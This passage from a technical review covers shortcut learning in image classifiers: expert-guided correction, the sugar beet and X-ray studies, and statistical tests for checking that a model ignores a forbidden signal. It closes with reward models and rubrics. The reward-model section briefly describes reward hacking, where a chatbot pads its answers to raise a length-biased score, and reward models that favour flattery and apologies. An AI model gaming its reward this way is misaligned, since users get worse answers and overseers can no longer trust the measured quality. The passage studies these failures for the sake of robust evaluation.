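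The other option is to turn the expert's marks into a mask and retrain with a penalty, such as the loss from Ross and colleagues. That loss works only if the developer can calculate the model's slopes, while altered copies work with any model. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six correction methods, including these two. On clothing pictures with patches, an uncorrected network scored 58.3%. The table shows the change in percentage points after correction.

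| Area marked as irrelevant | Altered copies | Penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| The whole patch | +29.4 | +31.1 |
| Part of the patch | +3.4 | +24.2 |
| An arbitrary area | −1.2 | +1.4 |

When an expert's mark covers only part of the patch, the rest remains in the altered copies, and the model can still use it to get the answer. The penalty also needed only a few dozen marked images, considerably fewer than the altered copies did. The penalty is therefore the better choice when experts are short of time or likely to mark carelessly.

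Some methods did not make good use of the marks. One, which rewards a model for using the right evidence instead of penalising it for using the wrong evidence, did not improve accuracy on the clothing pictures. Another raised accuracy on images of digits by 18.2 points with correct marks and by 17.8 with arbitrary ones, so almost none of its gain there came from the expert's knowledge.

Friedrich and colleagues also found that a corrected model can look better than it is. On real photographs of skin lesions, they used a penalty based on one type of attribution map. Their score for how strongly those maps highlighted the shortcut fell from 35.2% to 0.9%, so an expert who saw only those maps would have thought the problem solved. In LIME's maps of the same model, however, the score fell only from 63.6% to 34.7%, and test accuracy did not improve.

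### The sugar beet study

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues tried the approach on a real scientific problem. They cut small discs from sugar beet leaves, some of them infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot, and placed the discs on agar, a nutrient jelly. They imaged the discs on five consecutive days, which gave 2,410 samples, 504 healthy and 1,906 infected. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Each sample had an ordinary colour image and a hyperspectral image, which records many wavelengths, including some that people cannot see.

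A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and infected samples). The researchers found this suspicious for such a difficult task, so they grouped the network's attribution maps by similarity. The maps highlighted the leaf in healthy samples but the agar in infected ones, even when the infected leaf had visible spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar reflected light differently under infected leaves.

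A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers then masked everything outside the leaf in each image and retrained the network with the penalty. The expert's one decision therefore applied to the whole dataset, and the study did not test a long series of individual corrections.

They had no test images without the shortcut, so they made some by replacing the background with an average colour.

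| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average of all backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The correction appeared to make the network worse on the original images. But the uncorrected network did no better than guessing on images with the last kind of background. This is good evidence that the correction changed how the network made its predictions, not just its maps. The leaves came from the same experiment, though, so the results do not show how well the network would work in a field.

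The correction did not fully work on the ordinary colour images. The researchers tried penalties of widely varying strength, but the network continued to use the background. They suggest that most of the useful information in the leaf lies at wavelengths that a colour image does not record, and an expert's corrections cannot add information missing from the data.

Schramowski and colleagues state that the method assumes both that the explanations faithfully reflect what the model uses and that the expert's feedback is faithful. They relied heavily on the first assumption, because they chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the maps. The experiments with masks on X-rays, described earlier, show that this assumption can fail. On the second assumption, the researchers note that even scientists do not always know the right reasons. Nobody could say for certain what an early infection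 should look like on these leaves, so the researchers penalised the model for using the background instead of rewarding it for using particular spots.

### Correcting named concepts

An attribution map shows where a model found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. In an example from *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020), each handwritten digit had its own colour in the training images. A network scored 100% on those images and 23% on test images with different colours. When it mistook a zero for a nine, the map correctly highlighted the zero, although the network was relying on the colour of those pixels. A mask would be useless because the shape and the colour occupy the same place.

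The proposed system first lists the shape, size, material and colour of each object in a picture, then classifies the picture from the list. An expert can then give a rule such as "never focus on the color", which applies to every picture at once. In tests on computer-generated scenes, explanations based on the list exposed shortcuts that maps alone did not.

A *concept bottleneck model* applies a similar idea more generally. A network first scores human-readable concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and a simple final layer predicts the answer from those scores alone. If the network misses a lesion, a radiologist can correct that score to get a new diagnosis for that patient, but has to remove a concept to correct the model for all patients.

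In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) found that removing spurious concepts without retraining the model is not enough. They asked six people to pick out the spurious concepts in two models that sort water birds from land birds. In the training photographs, most water birds appeared against water and most land birds against land. One model used 10 to 30 written concepts, and the other used 100 to 200 concepts represented by patches of training images. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

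| Treatment | Written concepts | Image patches |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Removing the marked concepts | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Removal and the researchers' retraining | 51.9% | 79.4% |

The model with few concepts may have depended so much on the backgrounds that it neglected the birds themselves. Ordinary retraining also let the shortcut return through a different background concept. In one case, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree" among the main concepts for land birds.

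The researchers' own method uses the marked concepts to find the photographs from which the model learns the shortcut. It scores every training photograph for concepts such as "beach", then makes a second dataset by shuffling the labels so that they no longer correlate with the scores. A classifier learns to tell the two datasets apart. If it gives a photograph probability *p* of coming from the shuffled set, that photograph gets weight *p*/(1 − *p*) in retraining.

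In the invented set of 800 X-rays, tagged diseased images make up 0.475 of the real data and would make up 0.25 after shuffling. For these images *p* is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.475), or 0.345, so the weight is 0.53. Makar and colleagues' formula gave the same weight, but this method doesn't require anyone to label the tag on each image. It also pastes or blends marked concepts into low-weight photographs, such as bamboo into a picture of a water bird on water.

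The results for the written concepts varied widely across the six sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. When a language model chose the concepts instead of the six people, worst-group accuracy was 58.3%. But the task did not require domain expertise, since anyone can see that a beach is not part of a bird. Enouen and Galhotra also acknowledge that poor feedback can cancel the gains. People can mark only the concepts on the list, so they would miss a shortcut that the model has mixed into a legitimate concept.

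### Turning a description into masks

Experts may prefer to describe a disease once instead of correcting hundreds of images. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, to turn a short description of each class into masks.

The method starts with the training images on which the classifier is most confident, because shortcuts tend to be easier to learn than real evidence. For each image, software computes an attribution map and divides the areas that raised the classifier's score into a few regions. The vision-language model receives the image, the regions and the expert's description. It identifies what each region covers and labels the region relevant or irrelevant. The irrelevant regions become a mask, and the developer retrains the classifier with the loss from Ross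 and colleagues.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 training X-rays, after adding tags to 50% of those showing healthy knees and 2.5% of those showing arthritic ones. Assuming the two classes were equal in size, about 95% of the tagged knees were healthy, so the classifier tended to miss arthritis in tagged images. In the test images, tags were equally common in both classes. The table shows results for three OpenAI vision-language models, averaged over seven runs.

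| Vision-language model | Rejected regions that did contain part of a tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 42% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.20 |

The gains had a standard deviation across runs of 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so the difference between those two models is uncertain, but better judgments do seem to help. The gain also depends on how the software divides the image. When it used a tool that outlines objects instead, the gain with GPT-4o fell to 0.11, because the tool often put the tag and part of the knee in the same region.

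The second task was to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Half of the 1,800 benign training images contained coloured bandages, but only ten of the 1,800 malignant ones did. The method again raised worst-group accuracy without lowering overall accuracy. The vision-language model rejected every region outside the lesion, including shadows and reflections that nobody had described. In the knee task, it could not identify which parts of the joint mattered, so it rejected only the tags.

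The method corrected 256 knee images and 1,024 skin images. At two minutes per mask, a specialist would have needed about 8.5 hours for the knees and 34 hours for the skin lesions. A simpler method, which discards images until all groups are the same size, did even better on the worst-performing group of knee images, but it considerably reduced overall accuracy and required someone to label which images had tags.

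Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people to review the results. The reviewers agreed with the choice of irrelevant regions in 88% of cases and found that the retrained classifier's maps matched their expectations better in 86%. They had data-science backgrounds and were familiar with medical imaging, but radiologists or dermatologists might not agree with them. Domain experts are commonly left out in this way. Beckh and colleagues note that machine-learning scientists and developers are the ones who use explanations to debug models.

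### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew about the shortcut before they began. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected.

The researchers trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they marked the images of one class with a signal such as a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the model had placed in other classes. A model counted as a shortcut model if more than 85% of these predictions switched to the class linked to the signal. For a normal model, the share that switched had to stay below 10% for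 every signal.

The researchers then compared attribution maps from the two kinds of model using a measure of visual similarity. Two random images score close to 0, and anything above 0.75 counts as high. The table shows the range of scores across four types of map for the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Tag | Blur |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shortcut model's map and the true location of the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
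| Maps from both models, on images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Maps from both models, on images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

In the top row, a person already suspects the signal and looks at an image that contains it. The maps located the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur. In the middle row, the person sees only images without the signal, and a high score means that the shortcut model's maps look normal. Some scores are low, so the maps did differ, but a developer with only one model has no normal map for comparison.

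The bottom row measures the risk of a false alarm. Maps from normal models often highlighted the tag even though those models did not use it. An expert correcting such a model could therefore spend time fixing a problem that does not exist.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. One scores how much a prediction depends on a named concept, and the other finds the training images that most influenced the prediction. The first could reveal the tag only if someone thought to test "hospital tag" as a concept, and the second only if someone chose a tagged image to examine.

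They then showed explanations for dog-breed models to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned only some of the participants about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median rating for models that relied on a shortcut.

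| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but the typical participant rejected the faulty model only when given both a warning and concept scores. A vet or radiologist might have noticed more. Still, the result is a serious problem for the correction loop, because experts can't correct a shortcut they haven't noticed.

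The sugar beet study succeeded under easier conditions. Every image contained agar, the agar was clearly separate from the leaf, and an accuracy of 99% had already made the researchers suspicious. The loop can also uncover new shortcuts of this visible kind. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the use of coloured patches in skin photographs, they noticed in the maps that dark corners might be another shortcut.

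Asking experts about examples on which the model is uncertain is a good way to collect labels but a poor way to find shortcuts, because a model is often most confident when it uses a shortcut. In Koebler and colleagues' knee data, tags appeared in only 2% of the images on which the model was least certain, compared with 25% of randomly chosen images and 56% of those on which it was most confident.

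### Trust in the corrected model

People trust a model less if they see that its reasons are wrong. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated model learning to classify tiny black-and-white images. Without explanations, 35% believed it had learned the correct rule. With explanations, 65% believed this when the explanations came to match the correct rule and 12% when they did not, although the predictions were the same in all three cases.

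Schramowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with 106 people, whom they divided into three groups that saw correct explanations, wrong explanations or no explanations. The model's accuracy rose to 100% for everyone. People who saw wrong explanations trusted the model significantly less than the other two groups did. Correct explanations did not produce significantly more trust than no explanations.

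The participants in both studies only watched and did not correct the model, so these results do not show whether giving feedback makes people trust it more. Feedback might make them trust the model too much. Retraining can clean up the type of map the expert sees without improving the predictions, as happened with the skin photographs, and an expert who had worked on the corrections could easily take the cleaner maps as proof that the corrections worked.

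### When the expert relies on the shortcut too

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that people must be aware of a shortcut before they can prevent a model from using it. Suppose a model correctly identifies a collapsed lung, and its explanation map highlights an area that contains both the lung and a chest tube. A radiologist will approve the explanation if they do not think about the tube, or if they also treat it as a sign of a collapsed lung. The developer then counts the answer as right for the right reason and changes nothing. Further rounds of feedback will not help if the radiologist makes the same judgment each time, and neither will a second radiologist who judges the tube the same way.

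Retraining can even make the model worse. If the model has found a real sign of disease that the radiologist does not know about, the radiologist may mark it as irrelevant, and the penalty will then discourage the model from using it. If the radiologist also labelled the training images and tended to overlook collapsed lungs without tubes, the labels contain the same mistake as the model.

Friedrich and colleagues' test used arbitrary marks, so it is weak evidence about an error that an expert repeats on every image. The developer needs information that does not depend on the radiologist's habit. A technician could explain when staff insert the tubes, and the hospital could supply X-rays taken before treatment, with diagnoses confirmed by a later scan.

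## Testing whether the model has stopped using the forbidden signal

Suppose a developer has retrained the X-ray model to ignore hospital tags, and a doctor must decide whether to approve it. As earlier examples showed, neither a high score on the ordinary test images nor cleaner attribution maps would prove that the model ignores the tag. The doctor needs evidence about the model's predictions, which four tests can provide:

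1. **Swap test:** change only the tag in each image and count the predictions that change.
2. **Group test:** measure accuracy for every combination of disease and tag.
3. **New-source test:** use images from a hospital where the tag is absent or usually marks healthy patients.
4. **Stand-in test:** look for other features that carry the same information as the tag.

The developer should also run each test on the old model, which is known to use the tag. If the old model passes, the test is too weak to justify approving the new one.

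### Listing suspects and setting limits in advance

Researchers need a list of signals the model might wrongly rely on before they can test for them. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) worked with 92 experts to identify 18 common flaws in how researchers test systems that analyse surgical videos. One is overlooking spurious correlations. For example, a model might infer which instruments are present from the colour of the surgeon's gloves.

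The project produced tick-box lists of 124 recommended practices. One is to use clinical expertise to flag variables that could not plausibly cause the outcome but may accompany it because of workflow, equipment or a hospital's habits. Developers should then check how these variables relate to the labels, alter them to see how the model responds, and measure performance in subgroups. The experts also advise setting limits in advance, including failures that rule out using a system regardless of its average score. They intend the lists to be a collection to choose from, not an exhaustive checklist.

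A clinician following this advice would probably flag a hospital tag or a chest tube, but could miss asthma because it is a plausible cause of death from pneumonia. The clinician should therefore also ask which correlations depend on how the hospital currently treats patients.

### Changing only the tag

Suppose the developer takes 400 X-rays, adds a tag to those without one and removes the tag from the rest. If 60 predictions change, that is 15% of them. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400), or about 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 18.5%.

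If no predictions change, the true rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of *r*, the chance of seeing no changes in 400 images is (1 − *r*)⁴⁰⁰, which is 5% when *r* is about 0.75%. At that rate, about 150 predictions a year would depend on the tag in a hospital that takes 20,000 X-rays a year.

These calculations assume 400 independent images. If the images came from 100 patients, and all four images of each patient gave the same result, the interval around 15% would widen to about 8% to 22%, and finding no changes would be compatible with a true rate of 3%. Reinke and colleagues found that accounting for which frames came from the same video made intervals 2.3 times as wide for one measure of how well software outlines instruments, and 13.3 times as wide for one measure of how well it recognises surgical actions. Only one of the 46 conference papers they reviewed reported confidence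 intervals.

A swap test, which changes the forbidden signal and checks whether the prediction changes, can reveal a shortcut that is not apparent from ordinary accuracy. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to detect fluid around the lungs, varying how strongly the fluid was correlated with the direction from which the X-ray was taken. When they used an image generator to change the direction, 11% of predictions changed for the model trained without the correlation and 47% for the model trained with the strongest correlation. On real images, the AUC of all ten models was between 0.72 and 0.84.

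The 11% also shows why a raw count needs a baseline. Predictions can change simply because the edit disturbed the image, so the developer should also make a control edit of the same kind, such as covering an equally large patch elsewhere. Suppose the control edit changes 12 of the 400 predictions, and the tag edit also changes six of those 12. If the tag edit changes 48 more predictions than the control overall, the difference is 12 percentage points, with an interval of about 8.4 to 15.6 points.

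A test for shortcuts can flag harmless edits if it uses the wrong baseline. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) first used flips, crops and colour changes as the baseline, and the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. The test flagged none when the baseline was harmless edits of that kind.

A model that calls every patient healthy also passes a swap test, because its prediction never changes. The developer can check for this by erasing the real evidence of disease, which should change the answer. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) compares how often a model stops reporting a lesion after software erases it with how often the model does so after the same software erases a patch of the same shape elsewhere. The difference is zero for any model that always gives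 the same answer. Gurram tried 12 changes to training or system design and 270 decision rules. Every apparent gain came from making models more likely to answer "absent" or refer the case to a doctor, rather than from better recognition of erased lesions.

Counting changed predictions can miss a shortcut when several shortcuts favor the same prediction. Suppose a model adds 1 point for a shadow and 2 points each for a tag, a corner marker and a dark border, and subtracts the same amounts when they are missing. It predicts "diseased" if the total is positive. An image with all four features gets a score of 7. Removing the tag lowers the score to 3, so the prediction doesn't change even though the model uses the tag. When Alavi planted eight shortcuts in photographs of cats and dogs, a test that counted changed predictions found none of them in three of five runs. A test that measured changes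 in the score found all eight. The developer should therefore report both measures.

### Checking the edited images

A model can appear to ignore the forbidden signal because the edit meant to change that signal failed. Alavi used one program to replace the backgrounds in bird photographs and other images, and another to approve the results. The edits rarely damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% of the approved edits changed the background from one type to the other. If only 30% of the tag edits worked, a model that changed its prediction after 15% of successful edits would appear to change it after only 4.5% of all edits. A result of no changes in 400 images would rest on only 120 real tests, so the true rate could still be about 2.5%.

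Edits can also leave traces, so a model trained on edited images may learn to recognise the editing software. The final test should therefore use a different tool. In Gurram's experiments, a model wrongly reported intact lesions as absent 43% of the time after an edit with an unfamiliar tool. Using control edits during training reduced this to between 16% and 23%.

The expert has to check that the disease is gone from an edited image, as well as that the image looks real. Gurram had two trainee physicians examine images without knowing which had been edited. They were barely better than chance at spotting the edits, but they still saw the supposedly erased disease in 54.7% of their readings of erased images, so a model that reported disease in those images might have been right. The erasures were most convincing in images from inside the colon, where current commercial models still reported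 45% of the erased growths.

Edits that add a disease can be misleading too. In *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist and a radiology resident judged 800 edited X-rays and found 93% realistic. But for most conditions other than an enlarged heart, 35% to 50% of the images also showed an enlarged heart that the researchers had not requested. A model would often have been right to change its prediction for heart disease on those images. The radiologist and resident also saw no unedited images for comparison, which may have made the edits seem more realistic than they were.

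*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues instead that an edit need not be clinically plausible if the purpose is to understand what a classifier responds to. That is reasonable when a developer is searching for shortcuts, but less suitable for a final count, because a reaction to an impossible image may never matter in a hospital.

For the tag test, a technician should confirm that the added tags look like real ones, and a radiologist should confirm that the diagnosis has not changed. If they find no faults in 50 randomly chosen edits, the true share of faulty edits could still be about 5.8%.

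### Testing the groups and a new hospital

The group test needs enough images in the rare groups. The invented set of 800 X-rays has only 20 tagged healthy patients. If the model is right on 19 of them, its accuracy is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. With 190 right out of 200, the interval narrows to about 91% to 98%.

Comparing error rates can reveal the tag's influence more directly. The developer could compare tagged and untagged X-rays from healthy patients. If the model calls 30% of the tagged ones diseased but only 5% of the untagged ones, the tag or something that accompanies it is probably responsible. *UNMASK* uses a similar comparison to screen text classifiers before anyone spends time on edits. It takes texts that contain a suspicious cue but lack the label associated with it, and checks whether the model predicts that label more often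 than when the cue is absent.

The doctor can also test the model at a hospital without tags, but overall accuracy there can mislead. A model that relied entirely on the tag would call everyone healthy. If only 10% of the patients were ill, it would be right 90% of the time while missing every case. The doctor should look at accuracy for sick and healthy patients separately. At a hospital that tags 95% of its healthy patients and 5% of its sick ones, the same model would be right only 5% of the time.

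Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found an accidental test of this kind in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many training photographs of cartons carried a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the test photographs of cartons did. A standard network classified 48% of the test cartons correctly, compared with 76.1% of all test images. When the researchers added a watermark to every test image, its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, while its overall accuracy fell to 49.4%. Adding the watermark confirmed that it affected the network's predictions, which the low score on cartons alone could not have done.

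The most demanding version of the new-source test reverses the correlation between the signal and the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tested correction methods this way. On artificial images of digits, the methods did not substantially outperform ordinary training when the signal had matched the label in up to 85% of the relevant training cases. At 95%, most of them improved AUC by about 5 to 10 points. A method that works on a benchmark with an extreme correlation may therefore do little for a hospital whose data has a moderate one.

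### Looking for stand-ins

A model that ignores the tag may still recognise the hospital from other parts of the image. Cooke and colleagues list clues that X-ray models can use, including markers on the image, medical devices, and signs of a patient's age, sex or size. The camera, the subject of *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), can also be a clue.

The developer can cover the tags and train a separate classifier to identify the hospital from the numbers that the X-ray model computes before it gives an answer. If the classifier succeeds, those numbers still contain information about the hospital, but the X-ray model may not use it. The developer can check by comparing the model's predictions between hospitals for patients with the same diagnosis. Suppose the model calls 30 of 200 healthy patients diseased at the hospital whose images had tags, and 10 of 200 at the other. The difference is 10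 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16.

An expert then has to explain the difference. For example, healthy patients at the first hospital might have more scars from old infections, and those scars look like disease. Some stand-ins, such as the patient's position, also carry medical information. Xing and colleagues point out that patients with a lot of fluid around their lungs are less mobile, so staff more often X-ray them lying down. Penalising the model for every trace of position could therefore remove evidence of how ill the patient is.

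Models can also use signs of one disease to predict another. When Cooke and colleagues added a single disease to normal X-rays, all four existing models they tested also changed their predictions for other diseases. Some of those changes may have been correct because the edits introduced enlarged hearts, but adding fluid in the lungs should not make a model more likely to predict a hernia.

If nobody can name a stand-in for the forbidden signal, the model's mistakes may suggest one. Alavi had software describe the images that a model got wrong or was unsure about, compare them with images the model got right with confidence, and test the differences as possible shortcuts. In photographs with two planted shortcuts, the background and a watermark, the method found both. In one run, it found the watermark only after the model had stopped using the background, so a single search before correction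 would have missed it.

### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Li and colleagues built a set of pictures to study this problem. Each shows a car in front of a background, with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

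They then trained networks with a method that focuses on whichever labelled group the model does worst on. The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was than on pictures like those in the training set.

| Labels used in training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
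| Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Background and object | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for the background more than doubled the drop in accuracy from a misleading object, and correcting for the object doubled the drop from a misleading background. Worst-group accuracy would have hidden this because it depends on the pictures in which both mislead, and accuracy on those pictures rose from 28.4% to 39.5% when the network learned to ignore the background. Li and colleagues therefore report the drop for each shortcut separately.

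Alavi explains the effect with a simplified model that adds up its evidence. Suppose the car's shape counts for 3 points, the background for 4 and the object for 2. If only the background is misleading, the total is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, so the model is right, but only because the object offsets part of the background's effect. If the model ignores the object, the total falls to 3 − 4 = −1 and the model is wrong. When the background and the object both mislead, ignoring the object raises the total from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy for particular groups.

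Experiments with neural networks largely agreed. Alavi combined photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. Training a network to ignore the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but on images where only the watermark was misleading, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training it to ignore both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In the test with eight planted shortcuts, removing four lowered accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on images where only the other four were misleading. *MiMu* (2025), which presents another method for handling several shortcuts, describes the effects of their interactions as unknown, so Alavi's simple addition of effects may not hold for every model.

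A correction can create the opposite shortcut. Cooke and colleagues trained a model on edited X-rays to stop it from treating one disease as a sign of others. Because each edit was meant to add only one disease, the model learned to underestimate the chance that a patient had two.

Li and colleagues' own method trains a separate final layer for each kind of alteration, such as a changed background, and combines the layers' outputs. It reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. But someone has to name the shortcuts first, so the method would not correct for any that the experts left off their list.

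### Signing off the model

The doctor and developer should agree on limits before they see any results. The limits below are invented examples for the X-ray model, and a hospital would have to choose its own based on the harm errors could cause.

| Test | Requirement | Work for the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | The tag edit changes at most 2 percentage points more predictions than the control edit, even at the upper end of the interval | Check a sample of edits for realism, an unchanged diagnosis and a correctly changed tag |
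| Group | Accuracy is at least 90% in all four groups, even at the lower end of the interval | None, unless a diagnosis is in doubt |
| New source | The model finds at least 90% of sick patients and clears at least 90% of healthy ones | Confirm how the hospital uses tags and makes its diagnoses |
| Stand-in | Error rates for patients with the same diagnosis differ by at most 5 points between hospitals | Judge whether a suspected stand-in carries medical information |

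If the model fails any test, the developer should correct it and repeat all four, because the correction may have strengthened another shortcut. Each repeat should use new X-rays. A model adjusted until it passes on the same 400 may only have been fitted to those X-rays, and the intervals would no longer be valid.

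## Expert criteria in language models and reward models

An expert can approve or forbid individual columns in a table, but a medical chatbot's answer has a length, a tone, a layout and many other features that nobody has listed. A physician can still say what a good answer must do. If a patient reports chest pain that began an hour ago, for example, the answer must tell them to call an ambulance. Developers call a list of such criteria a *rubric*. A rubric specifies the legitimate evidence of quality but usually not the spurious signals.

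### How a reward model comes to prefer long answers

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, which scores answers in place of human judges. People first compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a number, then learns a score *r* for each answer so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

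If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted probability is 88%. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

Suppose people chose the longer answer in 750 of 1,000 comparisons, because careful answers tend to contain more detail. A reward model that only counted words would predict 75% of their choices, and a chatbot could raise its score by padding its answers. This is *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

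Reward models can also rely on wrong signals other than length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of reward models and people on answers rewritten to change one feature. The two differed most on vagueness and jargon, by more than 50%, and least on structured layouts, by about 15%. Such signals can already be present in the comparison data used for training. *UNMASK* automatically searched a collection of preferences and found that an apologetic refusal multiplied by 161 the odds that a safety answer was preferred. An expert would probably call the refusal legitimate evidence and the apology spurious. In another group of questions, length and heavy formatting were associated with rejected answers, so a rule that always penalises or always rewards length would sometimes be wrong.

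### Training on answers that differ in one respect

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present Crome, a method that specifies what should matter and never has to name what should not. It has five steps:

1. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy, relevance and clarity.
2. A language model rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse in one of these respects. If the question is why antibiotics don't cure colds, a worse version might blame colds on bacteria and leave the rest alone. The better answer in each pair gets the label "preferred".
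3. The developer attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question, such as how to mend a bicycle tyre, and labels each pair a tie.
4. The developer keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. The reward model trains on the original comparisons and the new pairs together.

The ties correct a side effect of the rewriting. A clearer answer may also be shorter, so the reward model could learn to prefer short answers. Neither explanation of antibiotics helps to mend a tyre, but one is still shorter, and the tie teaches the model to ignore that difference. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the first answer being better, a tie adds this to the training error:

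−½ × [log *p* + log(1 − *p*)]

The error is lowest, at 0.69, when *p* is 50%. It rises to 1.13 when *p* is 88%.

An expert might object that some differences matter whatever the question. Dangerous medical advice is worse than harmless medical advice even when the question is about tyres, and labelling the two a tie could teach the model to ignore the danger. The results do not show this damage. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, for models built on Google's Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

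| Questions | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

The size of Crome's lead depended on the set-up. When the researchers trained the same model to score answers one at a time, Crome's average lead over RRM shrank to 2 percentage points, and it did 3.3 points worse than RRM on hard chat.

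The researchers also tested the models on versions of the benchmark altered by, for example, paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to the unaltered benchmark, almost as much as RRM's, which fell by 21.5%. Most of Crome's advantage on altered text therefore came from its higher accuracy on the unaltered benchmark, and only a little from being less sensitive to irrelevant changes.

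A language model, not a domain expert, named Crome's attributes. Replacing Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with a weaker model for this work lowered the average from 87.8% to 85.2%, which is still above RRM's average. So the method does not depend on the best available model, but this result does not show whether a domain expert would have chosen different attributes.

### Whether people would name other criteria

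The best evidence on this question comes from rubrics for judging answers. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers that were hard to judge, often because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators wrote criteria for each question without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria on which the annotators agreed. Language models then judged the pairs with no criteria, with criteria they wrote themselves, or with the annotators' criteria.

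| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The same judge did 22 to 28 percentage points better with human criteria than with its own. Five systems for generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria each system wrote matched none of the human ones. The system that recovered the most started from general criteria that people had chosen.

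People were better than the model at noticing that a question had no proper answer. One user asked about the savings on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human criteria required the chatbot to ask for the rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic, so they favoured an answer that used a made-up rate of 3%.

Most of these questions concerned general chat, coding and science, so the gap shows what careful annotators add, which may differ from what a cardiologist would add. The gap had also narrowed a few months later, when *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reported 82.8% on the same benchmark with model-written criteria, against 83.1% with human ones. Its method looks for criteria that separate good answers from bad ones, rather than criteria that only describe a good answer. Similar accuracy does not mean that the model named the same criteria as the humans.

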